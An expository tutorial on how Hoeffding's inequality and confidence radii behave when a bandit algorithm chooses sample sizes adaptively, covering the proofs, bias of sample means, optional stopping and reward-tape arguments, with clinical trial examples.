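# Tail bounds on sample means when the algorithm chooses the sample sizes

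## Hoeffding's bound and the sample sizes it assumes

Hoeffding's inequality, published by Wassily Hoeffding in 1963, bounds the probability that the average of independent, bounded observations differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to put an interval around an estimate when they know only the range of the underlying distribution. The inequality assumes that the number of observations was fixed before any were collected. Many procedures break this assumption by using the data so far to decide what to measure next and when to stop. The inequality can then fail, so a proof about such a procedure must either show that the inequality still applies or use a wider interval.

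### The setting

A clinic compares three treatments on 300 patients, who arrive one at a time. Each patient receives one treatment, and the doctor records how well it worked as a number between 0 and 1. The simplest plan is to cycle through the treatments in order. Each treatment then gets exactly 100 results, a number known before the first patient arrives.

Mathematicians study this situation as the stochastic multi-armed bandit. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, the pathologist William R. Thompson introduced such problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice and people and had the human subjects play a slot machine with two levers.

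In general there are K options, called arms, and T rounds, where T is the horizon. In each round an allocation rule picks one arm, and only that arm's reward, a number in [0,1], is observed. Arm i's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution with unknown mean μ_i. Real patients fit this model only roughly, and Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls the assumption of identically distributed patients idealized.

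An allocation rule is any procedure that uses past observations to choose the next arm, including one that ignores them, like the clinic's rotation. A rule whose choices do depend on the observations is adaptive. The count N_i(t) is the number of times the rule has picked arm i in the first t rounds, and the sample mean of arm i is the average of those N_i(t) rewards. N_i(300) is always 100 under rotation, but it is random under an adaptive rule, even if the rule is deterministic, because its choices depend on random rewards.

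The gap Δ_i is the difference between the best arm's mean and the mean of arm i. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always playing the best arm, and it has a simple expression in terms of gaps and counts:

regret = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i(T)].

Suppose the three treatments have true means 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the total loss from rotation is 100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.2 = 30, equivalent to losing 30 complete successes among 300 patients.

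A trial may also end early. A stopping time is a moment to stop that depends only on the data collected so far. One example is the first round after the thirtieth at which one treatment's sample mean leads the others by 0.2. The round at which the lead is the largest it will ever be is not a stopping time, because identifying it would require data from later rounds.

### The inequality

Let X_1, …, X_n be independent rewards from one arm with mean μ, let m_n be their average, and let n be a fixed number. For every ε > 0,

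P(m_n − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The same bound holds for the lower tail, P(m_n − μ ≤ −ε). The two-sided version is

P(|m_n − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

In the general form, given in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, each observation has its own range [a_i, b_i], and the probability that the sum exceeds its expectation by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σ(b_i − a_i)²). Setting every range to [0,1] and t = nε gives the version above.

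The factor 2 in the two-sided version comes from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the two events are "the average is too high" and "the average is too low". The union bound doesn't require independence, so it still holds when an adaptive rule makes the events dependent. For example, if each of three intervals misses its true mean with probability at most 0.05, the probability that at least one misses is at most 0.15.

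### The proof, and the step that fixes n

The argument uses the Chernoff method, which bounds a tail probability through the expectation of an exponential. *Concentration Inequalities* (Nowak, 2014), a set of lecture notes, contains the full argument for general ranges. Let Z_k = X_k − μ be the centred rewards and S = Z_1 + … + Z_n their sum. Then m_n − μ ≥ ε is equivalent to S ≥ nε.

1. Exponentiate. For any s > 0, S ≥ nε holds exactly when exp(sS) ≥ exp(snε).
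2. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative variable Y satisfies P(Y ≥ y) ≤ E[Y]/y for every y > 0. This gives P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(sS)].
3. Factor by independence: E[exp(sS)] = E[exp(sZ_1)] × … × E[exp(sZ_n)]. **This step needs a sample size fixed in advance.**
4. Apply Hoeffding's lemma, by which each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The bound becomes exp(ns²/8 − snε).
5. Optimise the exponent. The quadratic ns²/8 − snε is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals −2nε².

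Step 3 uses the fact that the expectation of a product of n independent factors equals the product of their expectations. If N_i(t) replaces n, the sum has a random number of terms, and that number may depend on the terms themselves. Conditioning on N_i(t) = n does not fix this in general because, as Slivkins points out, the n rewards need not be independent given that count. If the count is chosen independently of the rewards, conditioning on it is harmless because it leaves their distribution unchanged. Step 5 also uses n, though less visibly. The best s is 4ε, so choosing ε to suit a particular sample size also fixes s for that size.

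Hoeffding's lemma is where the boundedness of the rewards comes in. For a variable Z with mean zero and values in [a, b], it gives

E[exp(sZ)] ≤ exp(s²(b − a)²/8) for every real s.

For a centred reward, a = −μ and b = 1 − μ. The exponential function is convex, so between a and b its graph lies below the straight chord joining its endpoints. Replacing exp(sZ) by the chord and taking expectations gives

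E[exp(sZ)] ≤ (1 − μ) exp(−sμ) + μ exp(s(1 − μ)).

The right-hand side is the value for a reward that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so this reward is the worst case among all rewards in [0,1] with mean μ. The logarithm of the right-hand side is φ(s) = −μs + ln(1 − μ + μe^s). Both φ and its first derivative are zero at s = 0. The second derivative has the form ρ(1 − ρ) for some ρ between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives φ(s) ≤ s²/8.

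In the free online edition of *Bandit Algorithms*, the hint for the exercise on proving Hoeffding's lemma has a 4 in the denominator where the lemma needs an 8, although the Taylor argument in the same hint does give the 8. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes machine-checked proofs of both the lemma and the inequality, written in the proof-checking language Lean.

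After step 3, the proof uses boundedness only through the lemma, which suggests that it extends to a wider class of rewards. A variable X is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2) for every real s. A normal variable with mean zero and variance σ² satisfies this with equality, and sub-Gaussian variables are so named because their tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable of the same scale. By Hoeffding's lemma, a reward in [0,1], once centred, is sub-Gaussian with scale 1/2. The average of n independent centred variables of scale σ has scale σ/√n, and the same five steps give a one-sided bound of exp(−nε²/(2σ²)). An exponentially distributed variable, however, is not sub-Gaussian at any scale, because E[exp(sX)] is infinite once s is large enough.

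### From the inequality to a confidence radius

In practice the question usually runs the other way: given n and a tolerated error probability δ, how wide must the interval be? Setting 2 exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the fixed-sample confidence radius

r(n, δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The true mean lies within r(n, δ) of the sample mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For a one-sided bound, ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ).

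For the clinic, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, so the radius is √(ln 40 / 200) = √(3.689/200) ≈ 0.136. A treatment with a sample mean of 0.55 therefore has an interval from 0.414 to 0.686. The one-sided radius is about 0.122.

Hoeffding's radius of 0.136 is narrower than the 0.224 that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the same n and δ using only the variance, which is at most 1/4 for rewards in [0,1]. At δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's radius is 0.195, while Chebyshev's exceeds 1 and is useless. The normal approximation from the central limit theorem would give a narrower radius of about 0.098 for a fair coin, but the theorem describes a limit and gives no guarantee at n = 100. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn against the rule of thumb that 30 observations are enough for this approximation. If each of n observations is 1 with probability 1/n, the distribution of their sum does not approach a normal distribution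 as n grows. Hoeffding's radius holds for every n and every distribution on [0,1], but it ignores the variance. A treatment that works for one patient in a hundred still gets a radius of 0.136, although the standard deviation of its sample mean is only about 0.01.

Solving for n instead gives the sample size that achieves a chosen radius ε:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A radius of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 requires 185 observations, and a radius of 0.05 requires 738, since halving the radius quadruples the sample size. Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional observations than increasing precision. At n = 100, cutting δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, widens the radius only from 0.136 to 0.204, because the radius depends on δ only through a logarithm. This helps any method that handles adaptive sampling by applying the fixed-sample bound at a smaller δ.

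Authors write the same radius differently, which can cause errors when someone copies constants from one proof into another. Slivkins uses √(2 ln T / n) for rewards in [0,1], which is r(n, δ) with δ = 2/T⁴. Lattimore and Szepesvári mostly assume rewards of scale 1 and write √(2 ln(1/δ) / n), which is twice the one-sided radius for rewards in [0,1].

### Why let the data set the counts

The sample size that a comparison needs depends on the gap, which is unknown beforehand. If two arms have equal counts and both intervals contain their true means, the intervals are certain to separate once the radius falls below a quarter of the gap. At δ = 0.05 per arm, that takes 185 observations of each arm when the gap is 0.4, and 2,952 when it is 0.1. A count fixed in advance will therefore be larger than necessary for the first gap or too small for the second.

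Another reason to choose sample sizes adaptively is that it can reduce regret. In the example above, rotation loses 0.1 per patient for as long as the trial lasts. A better non-adaptive plan tries each arm a preset number of times and then commits to the one with the highest sample mean. Slivkins shows that, with the best preset number and a fixed number of arms, this plan's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A rule that drops an arm as soon as its interval lies wholly below another's lowers this bound to √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 10,000 and 1,000.

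Another adaptive rule, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), always plays the arm with the largest sum of sample mean and confidence radius. An arm can have the largest sum because its sample mean is high or because it has few observations. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of arms, UCB's regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

The counts that such rules produce can vary widely from run to run. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026) prove in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* that, under a condition on the regret, the worst-case regret multiplied by the largest standard deviation of a final count is at least a constant times T^(3/2). A rule whose worst-case regret grows like √T, the slowest growth possible, must therefore have a count whose standard deviation grows in proportion to T, so treating that count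 as roughly constant would be hard to defend.

Under UCB, the radius itself affects the count, because it enters the ranking that decides which arm comes next. Substituting the random count into the formula gives √(ln(2/δ) / (2N_i(t))), and Lattimore and Szepesvári make the corresponding substitution when they define UCB. They describe the mismatch between a constant and a random sample size as, by and large, "merely an annoying technicality", but they also choose a smaller δ because of it. How much smaller δ has to be, or how much wider the interval, depends on what the allocation rule may do with the data. An analyst with a particular rule must therefore find out which radius is valid at N_i(t).

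## How data-dependent sample sizes distort a sample mean

The fixed-sample radius is valid at N_i(t) whenever arm i's own rewards had no influence on that count. We can check for such influence by imagining that each arm's rewards are written on a list, called a reward tape, before the first round, and that the arm's n-th pull reveals the n-th entry. If changing one entry on arm i's tape, with all other randomness held fixed, can never change N_i(t), Hoeffding's bound applies unchanged. If some such change can alter N_i(t), the proof fails, and whether the bound still holds depends on the details of the rule.

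### Counts that need no correction

A clinic that treats everyone who arrives before a closing date does not know its sample size in advance. The count N is random, but the results did not determine it (unless news of early successes attracts more patients). Conditioning on N proves the bound for such a count. Wijewardena (2023), in *Sub-Gaussian Random Variables, Tail Probability Bounds With Random Number of Samples*, gives the argument for sub-Gaussian variables. For rewards in [0,1] it runs as follows:

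P(|m_N − μ| ≥ r(N, δ))
= Σ_n P(N = n) · P(|m_n − μ| ≥ r(n, δ) | N = n)
= Σ_n P(N = n) · P(|m_n − μ| ≥ r(n, δ))
≤ Σ_n P(N = n) · δ = δ.

The third line drops the condition "N = n" because the count is independent of the rewards. The last line applies Hoeffding's inequality at each fixed n. The interval's width varies with N, but the analyst needs neither a wider radius nor a smaller δ.

The bound holds as long as the count is independent of the rewards in the average. The count may depend on coin flips, enrolment or the rewards of other arms. If an old drug's results determine how many patients receive a new one, the bound holds for the new drug's mean. An arm's own results may also determine its count if the average excludes them. For example, if a pilot study of 20 patients determines how many more to treat, the bound holds for the mean of the later patients, but not necessarily for the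 mean of all of them.

The plain bound can also be enough when the counts do depend on the rewards. In 2010 Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced an algorithm called Successive Rejects. Its aim is to name the best arm after T rounds, and rewards lost along the way do not matter. It runs in K − 1 phases. By the end of phase k it has pulled every surviving arm exactly n_k times, and it then drops the arm with the lowest sample mean. The numbers n_k come from a formula that uses only T and K:

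n_k = (T − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k)), rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

For the clinic with three treatments and 300 patients, L is 4/3, n_1 is 75 and n_2 is 112. One treatment gets 75 patients and two get 112, for a total of 299. The results determine which treatment gets only 75, so every final count is random and fails the tape check. But the algorithm compares sample means only when each remaining treatment has had 75 or 112 patients, and both numbers can be computed before the first patient arrives.

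Suppose the algorithm drops the best arm at the end of phase k. It has dropped only k − 1 arms before that, so at least one of the k worst arms remains, and the best arm's mean over its first n_k tape entries is no higher than that arm's. For a competitor with gap Δ, Hoeffding's inequality for the difference of two independent averages bounds the probability of this event by exp(−n_k Δ²). The event concerns fixed entries on two tapes, so it is defined even for an arm that the algorithm dropped early and never pulled n_k times. A union bound over phases and competitors then bounds the probability that the algorithm ever drops the best arm.

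With gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the clinic's error probability is at most exp(−3) + exp(−1.12) + exp(−4.48), or about 0.39. Audibert and colleagues simplify the sum to

K(K − 1)/2 · exp(−(T − K) / (L·H)).

Here H is the largest value of i/Δ_(i)², where Δ_(i) is the i-th smallest gap and the best arm's gap is set equal to the runner-up's. In the clinic, H is 200. The simplified bound is 0.985 for 300 patients, which is nearly useless, and about 0.00004 for 3,000.

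This guarantee covers the algorithm's choice of arm but not a confidence interval around a treatment's final mean, because the final count is 75 or 112 depending on the results. Such an interval misses the true mean with probability at most 2δ, by a union bound over the two possible counts.

### A failure small enough to enumerate

Slivkins illustrates the problem with a rule that pulls an arm in rounds 1 and 2, and again in round 3 only if both rewards were 0. Suppose each reward is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The possible runs are these:

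| Rewards | Probability | N | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 3 | 0 |

The expected sample mean is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/24 = 13/24, although the true mean is 1/2. It is too high because the rule takes more samples after a low start, which can raise the mean, but stops after a high start.

Conditioning on N no longer helps. Given N = 2, the pairs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally likely, so each reward is 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. The rewards are also not independent, because if the first is 0, the second must be 1.

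Step 3 of Hoeffding's proof therefore fails, but the inequality still holds. Checking the table row by row shows that, for every δ, the sample mean lies outside r(N, δ) with probability at most δ. The rule can add at most one optional pull, which is too little to distort the sample mean much.

### A stopping rule that always violates the bound

With unlimited pulls, a rule can make the bound fail in every run. The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a sum of independent variables strays over an infinite run. Let S_n be the sum of n centred rewards with variance v > 0. With probability 1, the largest values that the ratio

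S_n / √(2vn · ln ln n)

keeps returning to, as n grows, approach exactly 1. The sum therefore exceeds half of √(2vn · ln ln n) at infinitely many n.

Multiplying Hoeffding's radius by n gives a boundary for the sum, n · r(n, δ) = √(n · ln(2/δ) / 2). This boundary grows like √n, while the sum's largest deviations from its mean grow like √n · √(ln ln n), where the extra factor increases very slowly but without bound.

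Consider a sampler that pulls one arm until the first n at which |m_n − μ| ≥ r(n, δ), and then stops. Wijewardena proves that a one-sided version of this sampler stops with probability 1, and the same argument works here. Once v · ln ln n is at least ln(2/δ), half of √(2vn · ln ln n) lies on or above Hoeffding's boundary. The sum is certain to exceed that half at some later n, so it must cross the boundary if it has not done so already. At the stopping time N,

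P(|m_N − μ| ≥ r(N, δ)) = 1,

where a fixed sample size would give at most δ. Choosing a smaller δ only postpones the crossing. The one exception is an arm whose reward never varies.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds at every fixed n. In any run, the mean lies outside the radius at some sample sizes and inside it at others, and the sampler stops at one where it is outside. The wait can be extremely long. For a fair coin and δ = 0.05, the radius is 2.7 standard deviations, and ln ln n is still only about 3 when n is a billion. With a finite horizon T, the probability of a violation stays below 1.

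The sampler also needs the value of μ, which no real experimenter knows. But someone testing whether the mean equals a particular value can stop as soon as their test rejects that value. If the value is correct, they are running the first-crossing sampler and will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

### Repeated significance tests

Medical statisticians met this problem in trials whose organisers looked at the results as they came in. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe asked how likely a nominally significant result is within the first 50 tests, and whether the excess becomes noticeable only after a very large number. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the answer for two equally effective treatments, normally distributed responses with known variance, and equally spaced tests at the 5%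 level:

| Number of tests | Probability of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |
| unlimited | 1 |

The error rate rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Five tests nearly triple it, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by less than half. The last row again follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, this time with a boundary at 1.96 standard deviations instead of Hoeffding's.

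Pocock had reason to think the problem was common. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 investigators had analysed results while their trials were running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

Pocock recommended a stricter threshold at each test. Keeping the overall error at 0.05 requires a level of 0.0158 for each of five tests, or 0.0106 for each of ten. A union bound over ten tests would require 0.005. The exact threshold is about twice as large because successive tests share most of their data, so their errors tend to occur together.

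The correction can change a conclusion. By the fifth analysis of a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant if the trial had planned a single test but is above the 0.0158 threshold for five.

Some statisticians denied that the stopping rule matters. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) recalled a dispute with Frank Anscombe, a Bayesian who in 1963 called sequential analysis "a hoax". Anscombe held that the interpretation of a trial should depend on what was observed, so investigators should feel free to change their minds about when to stop. Armitage doubted that turning vague prior beliefs into numbers would help researchers communicate better.

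The two positions concern different quantities. A Bayesian posterior, computed from a prior and the data, is the same whatever rule ended the trial. Hoeffding's δ is a frequency over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, so anyone who quotes δ has to account for that rule.

### Which way the sample mean is biased

Repeated testing affects how often an interval misses. Adaptive sampling can also shift the average value of the estimate, as the 13/24 example showed, and the direction of the shift follows from a short calculation. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that if a trial ends at a stopping time and a given arm's expected count is finite, the expected sum of that arm's rewards is μ · E[N]. The sum is therefore exactly as large as it should be on average, and bias enters only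 when the analyst divides by N. Because the sum equals N · m_N,

E[m_N] − μ = −Cov(m_N, N) / E[N].

The sample mean is too low on average if it is positively correlated with the sample size N, and too high if the correlation is negative. In the 13/24 example, the covariance between the sample mean and N is −3/32 and E[N] is 9/4, which gives a bias of +1/24.

Most bandit algorithms do the opposite of the rule in that example and pull an arm more often after good results. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this pushes every arm's sample mean down. Their theorem has two conditions:

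- **Exploit.** If a rule picks an arm when its sample mean is low, it also picks that arm when the mean is higher and everything else, including the count, is the same.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When a rule does not pick an arm, that arm's data have no influence on which other arm it picks.

Under these conditions, each arm's expected sample mean at a fixed horizon is at most its true mean. The two are equal only if the arm's count does not depend on its own rewards. With two arms, the Exploit condition alone is enough for this result.

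The sample mean is distorted because lucky starts are corrected more than unlucky ones. An arm that starts with lucky rewards gets more pulls, which bring its average back towards μ. After an unlucky start, the algorithm pulls other arms instead, so the low average remains.

Nie and colleagues work out a case with two arms that pay 0 or 1. A greedy rule pulls each arm once and gives the third pull to whichever did better, with ties going to arm 1. The biases are

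−½ · μ_1(1 − μ_1) · μ_2 for arm 1, and −½ · μ_2(1 − μ_2) · (1 − μ_1) for arm 2.

With true means of 0.6 and 0.5 these are −0.06 and −0.05, so the better arm has the larger bias.

More data does not always remove the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated three normal arms with means 2, 1.5 and 1 over 500 rounds. Under lil'UCB, a version of UCB whose confidence radius follows the law of the iterated logarithm, the best arm's bias quickly approached zero. Under the greedy rule, it levelled off below zero, because that rule can permanently stop sampling the best arm after a few low draws.

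Shin and colleagues call the title of that work misleading for practitioners, since its theorem covers only an arm and a time chosen in advance. They accept the theorem and extend it. They analyze sampling, stopping and choosing separately, and define when each is optimistic by the effect of raising an entry on an arm's tape. Sampling is optimistic if a higher entry never reduces the number of samples from that arm, stopping is optimistic if it never delays the end of the experiment, and choosing is optimistic if it never causes the analyst to pass over an arm that would otherwise have been the one reported.

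Optimistic sampling alone provably biases the sample mean downward, while either optimistic stopping or optimistic choosing alone biases it upward. UCB, the greedy rule and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, all sample optimistically.

Stopping at the first success is a simple case of upward bias, because an early success ends the experiment before later rewards can lower the sample mean. If an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, and the experiment ends at the first 1, the sample mean after N pulls is 1/N. Its expected value is μ · ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ), which is about 0.69 for a fair coin and 0.26 for μ = 0.1.

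A clinic that stops a test when treatment A leads treatment B by enough overestimates A and underestimates B, which exaggerates the difference between them. Shin and colleagues confirmed both biases in 10,000 simulated runs of such a test. The bias was larger when A really was better, because those runs ended sooner.

Picking the treatment with the highest sample mean creates bias even if every sample size is fixed. Suppose three treatments each succeed half the time and a clinic gives each to 100 patients. Each sample mean is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.05. But the highest of the three averages about 0.54, so a report on the winning treatment alone will usually overstate its success rate.

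When a procedure combines all three kinds of adaptivity, the biases they cause can have opposite signs. When used to find the best arm, lil'UCB samples adaptively, stops when one arm has far more pulls than all the others together, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues proved that the reported arm's sample mean is always biased upward. Nie and colleagues proved that under the same sampling rule, every arm's sample mean is biased downward at a fixed time. These results concern different means, so a user of the algorithm has to know which one they have.

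Conditioning on the outcome can reverse the sign of the bias again. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2020) considers a company that tests a prototype and adopts it if its sample mean crosses an upper boundary. The sample mean is too high on average over all runs, but too low on average over the runs in which the company rejects the prototype. A manager who knew only of the overall upward bias would wrongly conclude that rejected prototypes are even worse than they looked.

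Bias does not reliably indicate whether Hoeffding's radius is valid. For a fair coin, the first-crossing sampler's mean always lies outside the radius, yet it is unbiased, because swapping all 0s and 1s reverses the sign of every deviation from 1/2 and leaves the stopping time unchanged. In the 13/24 example, the mean is biased but the radius is valid.

### How large the error can be

The expected squared error, or risk, captures both bias and spread. If the count is independent of the rewards and the variance is σ², the risk of the sample mean is exactly σ² · E[1/N]. This suggests defining an effective sample size,

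n_eff = 1 / E[1/N],

which gives a risk of σ²/n_eff. It is the harmonic mean of the count, so runs with very few pulls dominate it.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, show that nearly the same quantity controls the risk under adaptive sampling and stopping. Take an arm chosen in advance, with rewards of sub-Gaussian scale σ and a count that is never below b. Their bound then gives

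E[(m_N − μ)²] ≤ 4eσ² · (1 + ln(n_eff/b)) / n_eff, where e ≈ 2.718.

For rewards in [0,1], 4σ² equals 1. Compared with a sample size that is independent of the rewards, an adaptively chosen one adds at most a constant factor of about 11 and a logarithm.

Another of their examples shows that the expected count cannot replace n_eff. Two arms both have normal rewards with mean 0 and variance 1. The rule pulls arm 1 once. If the reward is more than 1.96 away from zero, which happens in 5% of runs, the rule plays arm 2 from then on. Otherwise it stays with arm 1.

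After 1,000 rounds the risk is about 0.28, far above the 0.001 or so that arm 1's expected count of 950 might suggest. The risk is this high because in one run out of 20 the sample mean is a single extreme reward that no later sample corrects. The effective sample size is 19.6, and it stays below 20 however long the experiment lasts. Even 1/n_eff, about 0.05, is smaller than the actual risk, so the bound needs its extra factor here. The bound is 2.2, about eight times the actual risk.

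That slack exists partly because the bound covers every sampling and stopping rule. Shin and colleagues describe a continuous random walk, stopped when it first crosses a sloping line, whose bias is exactly 1/√n_eff. So no general bound on the bias can improve on theirs by more than a constant and the logarithmic factor.

First-crossing rules also limit how tightly the error can be bounded relative to the final sample size. For any fixed n and variance σ², the expected value of n(m_n − μ)² is σ². Suppose instead that a rule makes at least b pulls, then stops at the first count N where the sum of centred rewards reaches σ√(N · ln ln N). The law of the iterated logarithm ensures that the rule stops, and N(m_N − μ)² is then at least σ² · ln ln N. Increasing b makes this arbitrarily large, so no finite bound on the expected value of N(m_N − μ)² holds for every stopping rule. For sub-Gaussian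 rewards, Shin and colleagues prove that the expected value of N(m_N − μ)² / ln ln N does have such a bound, provided that N is always at least 3.

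## Rewriting the process so that fixed-sample bounds apply

Suppose each arm's rewards are written on a tape in advance, and each pull of the arm reads the next one. Hoeffding's inequality holds for the mean of the first n rewards on the tape for every fixed n, although it can fail when the number of rewards depends on their values. To use this, the first step of a proof is to show that reading rewards from tapes produces data with the same distribution as drawing each reward at the time of the pull. The second step is to show that if an interval fails at the random count N_i(t), it also fails at some fixed n on the tape.

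### Reading rewards from a tape

Let X_{i,n} be the n-th entry on arm i's reward tape, which is the reward from that arm's n-th pull. The entries are independent draws from the arm's reward distribution. Slivkins also uses a reward tape in his textbook. The allocation rule may use past observations and its own randomness.

Suppose a doctor repeats a treatment after a success and switches after a failure, and the tapes for treatments A and B begin like this:

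| Treatment | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The doctor gives A to the first two patients. The first recovers and the second does not, so the third patient gets B, which also fails. The fourth patient gets A, whose third entry is a failure, and the fifth gets B, whose second entry is a success. After five rounds, A has three results with a mean of 1/3, and B has two with a mean of 1/2. Under any rule, arm i's sample mean after t rounds is the average of the first N_i(t) entries on its tape.

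In the original process, the reward is a fresh draw from arm i's distribution, made after the rule has picked i. An induction over rounds shows that the two processes have the same distribution:

1. Before round 1 both histories are empty, so the rule picks its first arm with the same probabilities in both.
2. Suppose the histories after t − 1 rounds have the same distribution. The rule turns a history into a choice of arm in the same way in both processes, so the history together with the next arm also has the same distribution.
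3. Fix one possible history in which arm i has had n − 1 pulls, and suppose the rule now picks i. Everything up to this point depended only on entries already read and on the rule's own coin flips. X_{i,n} is independent of all of these, so given the history and the choice it still has arm i's distribution, just as a fresh draw would.
4. The histories after t rounds therefore have the same distribution, and the argument repeats for the next round.

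The probability of any event that depends only on the arms picked and the rewards received is therefore the same in both processes. So a bound on such a probability that is proved with tapes also holds for a real experiment, which has no tapes.

One can also assemble a tape from a real run. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, part of a computer-checked project, defines the n-th entry as the reward from the arm's n-th pull, or a spare independent draw if that pull never happens. The spare draws matter because the rewards help determine which pulls happen. In the earlier example with expected sample mean 13/24, the third pull happens only if the first two rewards were 0. Filling the third entry with a fresh coin flip in all other runs makes the three entries independent and fair.

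### The central inclusion

Let m_{i,n} be the average of the first n entries on arm i's tape, and let r_n be any radius that depends only on n and constants. Let F_n be the event that the interval fails at n, which means |m_{i,n} − μ_i| ≥ r_n. If arm i has had at least one pull by round t, then

{interval fails at N_i(t)} = ⋃_{n=1}^{t} ({N_i(t) = n} ∩ F_n) ⊆ F_1 ∪ F_2 ∪ … ∪ F_t.

To prove this, take any run in which the interval fails. In that run the count is some number n between 1 and t, and the sample mean is the average of the first n entries. That average is at least r_n away from μ_i, so F_n has occurred.

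This step involves no probability, and it doesn't matter how strongly the count depends on the rewards. Conditioning on the count, as in the argument for independent counts, would require a bound on the probability of F_n given N_i(t) = n, and an adaptive rule can make that probability equal to 1. The inclusion instead drops the event N_i(t) = n altogether. What is left, F_n, concerns n independent rewards with n fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. By the union bound,

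P(interval fails at N_i(t)) ≤ P(F_1) + P(F_2) + … + P(F_t).

The drawback is that the right-hand side includes failures at sample sizes the rule may never reach. When only a few counts are possible, as under Successive Rejects, the sum includes only those terms. If the count can be anything from 1 to t, Hoeffding's radius only guarantees a failure probability of at most tδ. The first-crossing sampler shows that some widening of the radius is unavoidable. It remains to choose radii for which the probability that any F_n occurs is at most δ, using either a union bound over n or a supermartingale.

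If none of F_1, …, F_T occurs, arm i's interval contains μ_i in every round up to the horizon T in which the arm has data. This guarantee therefore holds at any stopping time up to T, and even at a round chosen with hindsight, such as the one in which a treatment's lead was largest.

### What the rule may use

The third step of the induction relies on two conditions. First, the rule may use every past reward, the round number and its own coin flips, but nothing that carries information about the reward it is about to receive. Second, the entries on each arm's tape must be independent draws from one distribution, so rewards that drift over time or that an opponent sets need other arguments.

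If a laboratory samples an arm that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and deletes each 0, every recorded reward is 1. After eight recorded rewards, Hoeffding's radius at δ = 0.05 is 0.48, so the interval around the sample mean of 1 is certain to miss the true mean of 0.5. A somewhat wider radius would only delay the failure, because the radius shrinks as rewards accumulate while the sample mean stays at 1. The bound fails because the n-th recorded reward is the n-th 1 on the tape instead of the n-th entry, so the recorded mean is not m_{i,n} and the inclusion does not apply to it. Keeping every reward solves the problem. Discarding every third reward, or discarding by coin flip, is also harmless because neither choice depends on the reward's value.

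A breach can be harder to spot when no one has seen the reward in advance. Suppose half of all patients have a mild form of a disease and recover with probability 0.8 on a new drug, while the rest have a severe form and recover with probability 0.4, so the drug's mean is 0.6. If the doctor examines each patient first and gives the new drug only to mild cases, the drug's sample mean approaches 0.8. The doctor can avoid this by choosing the treatment before the examination. Another option is to count "new drug, mild case" and "new drug, severe case" as separate arms with separate means.

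The rewards of different arms may be correlated, as when two drugs work on exactly the same patients. We can imagine that each patient arrives with a result for every treatment, and the doctor sees only one of them. As long as the next patient's results are independent of the past, the third step still holds, and the data have the same distribution as they would if the tapes were independent. The inclusion doesn't need independent tapes, because it deals with one arm at a time. Independence does matter for a proof that applies Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between two arms' averages, as the analysis of Successive Rejects does. LeanBandits includes the result needed for such a proof, which is that tapes assembled from a real run, with spare draws for the missing entries, are independent across arms.

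### Choosing when to bet

Joseph Doob proved a closely related theorem in *Note on Probability* (1936). A gambler watches a sequence of independent outcomes with the same distribution and uses only the earlier outcomes to decide whether to bet on the next one. If the gambler keeps betting forever, the outcomes they bet on are also independent and have the original distribution. In a bandit, pulling arm i corresponds to betting on its outcome.

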